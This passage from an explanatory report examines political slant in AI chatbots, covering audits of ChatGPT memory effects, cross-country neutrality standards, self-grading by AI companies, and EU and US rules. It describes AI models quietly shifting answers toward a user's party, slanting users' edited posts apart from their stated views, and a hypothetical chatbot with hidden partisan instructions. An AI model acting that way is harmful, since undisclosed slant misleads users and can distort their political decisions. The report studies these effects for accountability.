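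*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary analysis by Princeton researchers in the Algorithms+Elections Project, examines how far this happens in people's own accounts. It covers 160 American ChatGPT users in the last days before the November midterms. The researchers' software sent each political question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. The repeats show how much answers vary even when the setting stays the same. Claude and GPT models then rated all four answers from −3 (favours Democrats) to 3 (favours Republicans), without being told which had used memory.

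With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or very roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The judges found an outright endorsement in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. The answers seem to differ in emphasis, since sources and tone barely changed. No user could notice a shift that small from one answer, and an auditor who queries the model through OpenAI's developer interface would miss it, because those queries don't draw on past conversations.

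Asking a model for its opinions can also give the wrong picture of how it edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.41 between the views models expressed when asked and the slant they added to people's posts. The models spoke favourably of atheism but tended to slant posts against it.

### What counts as neutral

These audits use different standards of neutrality, which partly explains why they rank models differently. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted to American readers, but in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), GPT stood out for mostly neutral and balanced texts. The Chalmers team had six models complete 77 kinds of writing task on 107 Swedish issues, producing just over 148,000 texts, and compared the positions in them with those of the parties in parliament. Five of the models usually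 took positions near the middle, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender.

The political center in Sweden differs from the center in the United States. A chatbot that supports tax-funded health care for everyone agrees with most Swedish parties, but an American auditor would place it on the left. Even within one country, a chatbot could average out to the center by siding firmly with the left on schools and with the right on taxes.

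Another way to judge slant is to compare models' positions with voters'. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues did this on the 20 issues for which they had data from a political quiz website. The models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 17 of them, but on eight of the 20 they took a stronger position than either party's voters. For example, Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty, while the models consistently opposed it. The label "Democratic" therefore doesn't quite fit the models. The quiz-takers also chose to take part, so they may not represent voters in general.

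Conservative critics reject OpenAI's standard as too narrow. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a campaign group, disputed the company's claim that bias appears mainly under emotionally charged prompts, saying that its own, entirely neutral prompts had also drawn biased answers. One of them asked for a single word on whether Republicans or Democrats were more to blame for the 2025 government shutdown. The wording is calm, but it rules out a balanced answer. A model must either take a side by naming a party or decline to answer, which OpenAI's own test can also count against it.

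Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. The choice of definition matters most where the facts favour one side. Treating two claims equally is reasonable when they rest on different values, but if one of them is false, equal treatment gives readers a slanted picture of the evidence.

### Companies that grade their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic each chose the definition and the prompts, and each used its own model as the grader. A model may favour its own answers, but two results ease that concern somewhat. In Anthropic's results, Claude scored Gemini and Grok slightly above both Claude models. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of the encyclopedia that xAI generates with Grok, Grok rated its own articles as biased.

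Shared blind spots are harder to rule out. Claude and GPT-5 agreed on 92 per cent of Anthropic's even-handedness judgements, compared with 85 per cent agreement between human graders in a similar test. That shows consistency, but the models would also agree if both classed the same slanted text as neutral. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, when the two disagreed, GPT-5 had sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

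A company probably influences the result more by choosing the test than by choosing the grader. OpenAI built its evaluation partly to train its models, so later models may improve on the five measured faults without improving on others. Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed and then measures even-handedness. It published its results while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) reported, so it had a commercial reason to look neutral. But it released its prompts and grading instructions, which lets outsiders rerun the test or change the definition of even-handedness.

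Outside tests can be much less flattering. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked six models political questions for the Washington Post. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80 per cent of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments. AInauten's 2026 summary of the test mentions a limit of 30 words per answer, which leaves little room for a second side. The limit can't fully explain the result, because Gemini gave arguments from both sides in more than 90 per cent of its answers under the same limit.

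### What European law covers

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, in force since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

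A mild slant would rarely meet all of these conditions. If a booking site secretly favours hotels that pay commission, some guests will choose a noisier room than they otherwise would, which is hardly significant harm. A hidden political slant is more likely to qualify, because the Article also covers harm to groups. The company need not have intended to distort behaviour, since the effect is enough, but a default slant that nobody knew about would be hard to call purposeful manipulation. An audit of outputs can show that the text leans one way, but the Article requires evidence that the text changed people's decisions.

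Small effects might add up to a harm that no individual case reveals. Tsirtsis and colleagues model a social network in which an AI edits every post. Suppose everyone starts with an opinion of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 1, so that 0.5 reads as 0.55. If people give their original opinion a weight of 0.2 and their neighbours' edited posts a weight of 0.8, the settled opinion x satisfies:

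x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.1)

The solution is 0.64, so an edit of 0.05 eventually shifts opinion by nearly three times as much. Real networks are more complicated, and AI doesn't edit every post. Still, the researchers conclude that existing EU laws may not be enough to address this kind of risk.

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the Act have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated text in a machine-readable form. For systems on the market before 2 August, the marking duty began on 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Publishers must disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.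 Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

None of these duties requires a company to disclose which way its system leans or who paid for that slant. The marking duty also exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the meaning of the user's text. A provider might claim this exemption for a tool that makes opinions sound a little more extreme. The July 2026 amendments added prohibitions to Article 5, but Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* describes them as covering sexual imagery.

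Older consumer law poses a greater legal risk to the booking site. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader misleads consumers by hiding important information or a commercial motive if this is likely to change an average consumer's decision. The Directive does not require significant harm.

### What the American procurement rules cover

US federal rules on ideological neutrality in language models apply only to models that the government buys. President Trump ordered the rules in July 2025, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply them in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Models must be truthful about facts and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's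 outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies, and OMB also told them to review existing contracts, according to GovExec (2025). The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) repeats that agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models.

The table applies the European and American rules to four cases of mild, undisclosed slant. The entries are interpretations, since no court has decided such a case.

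| Case | EU ban on manipulation | EU transparency duties | US procurement rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A booking site favours hotels that pay commission | Probably not, for lack of significant harm | Disclosure of AI, not of the commission | No |
| A public chatbot has hidden instructions to favour one party | Possibly, with proof that it changed decisions and caused harm | Disclosure of AI, not of the instructions | No |
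| A company sells a US agency a model with the same instructions | Not if used only in the US | Not if used only in the US | Yes |
| A model sold to a US agency leans one way by default | Not if used only in the US | Not if used only in the US | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because OMB requires tools to be neutral in general but bars developers from encoding judgements only if they do so intentionally. A supplier could accept an audit that found a 60 per cent lean but say it was unintended. Agencies would then need the system prompt, the training instructions or the company's internal messages to show that the lean was intentional.

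They would also need a definition of neutrality. Hall, who worked on the study of perceived slant, complained in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had not yet explained how to define or measure ideological bias, which in effect left the choice to technology executives. The two principles can also conflict. If most readers from one party see an accurate answer about climate change as slanted, a supplier that softens it to seem neutral may breach the duty to be truthful.
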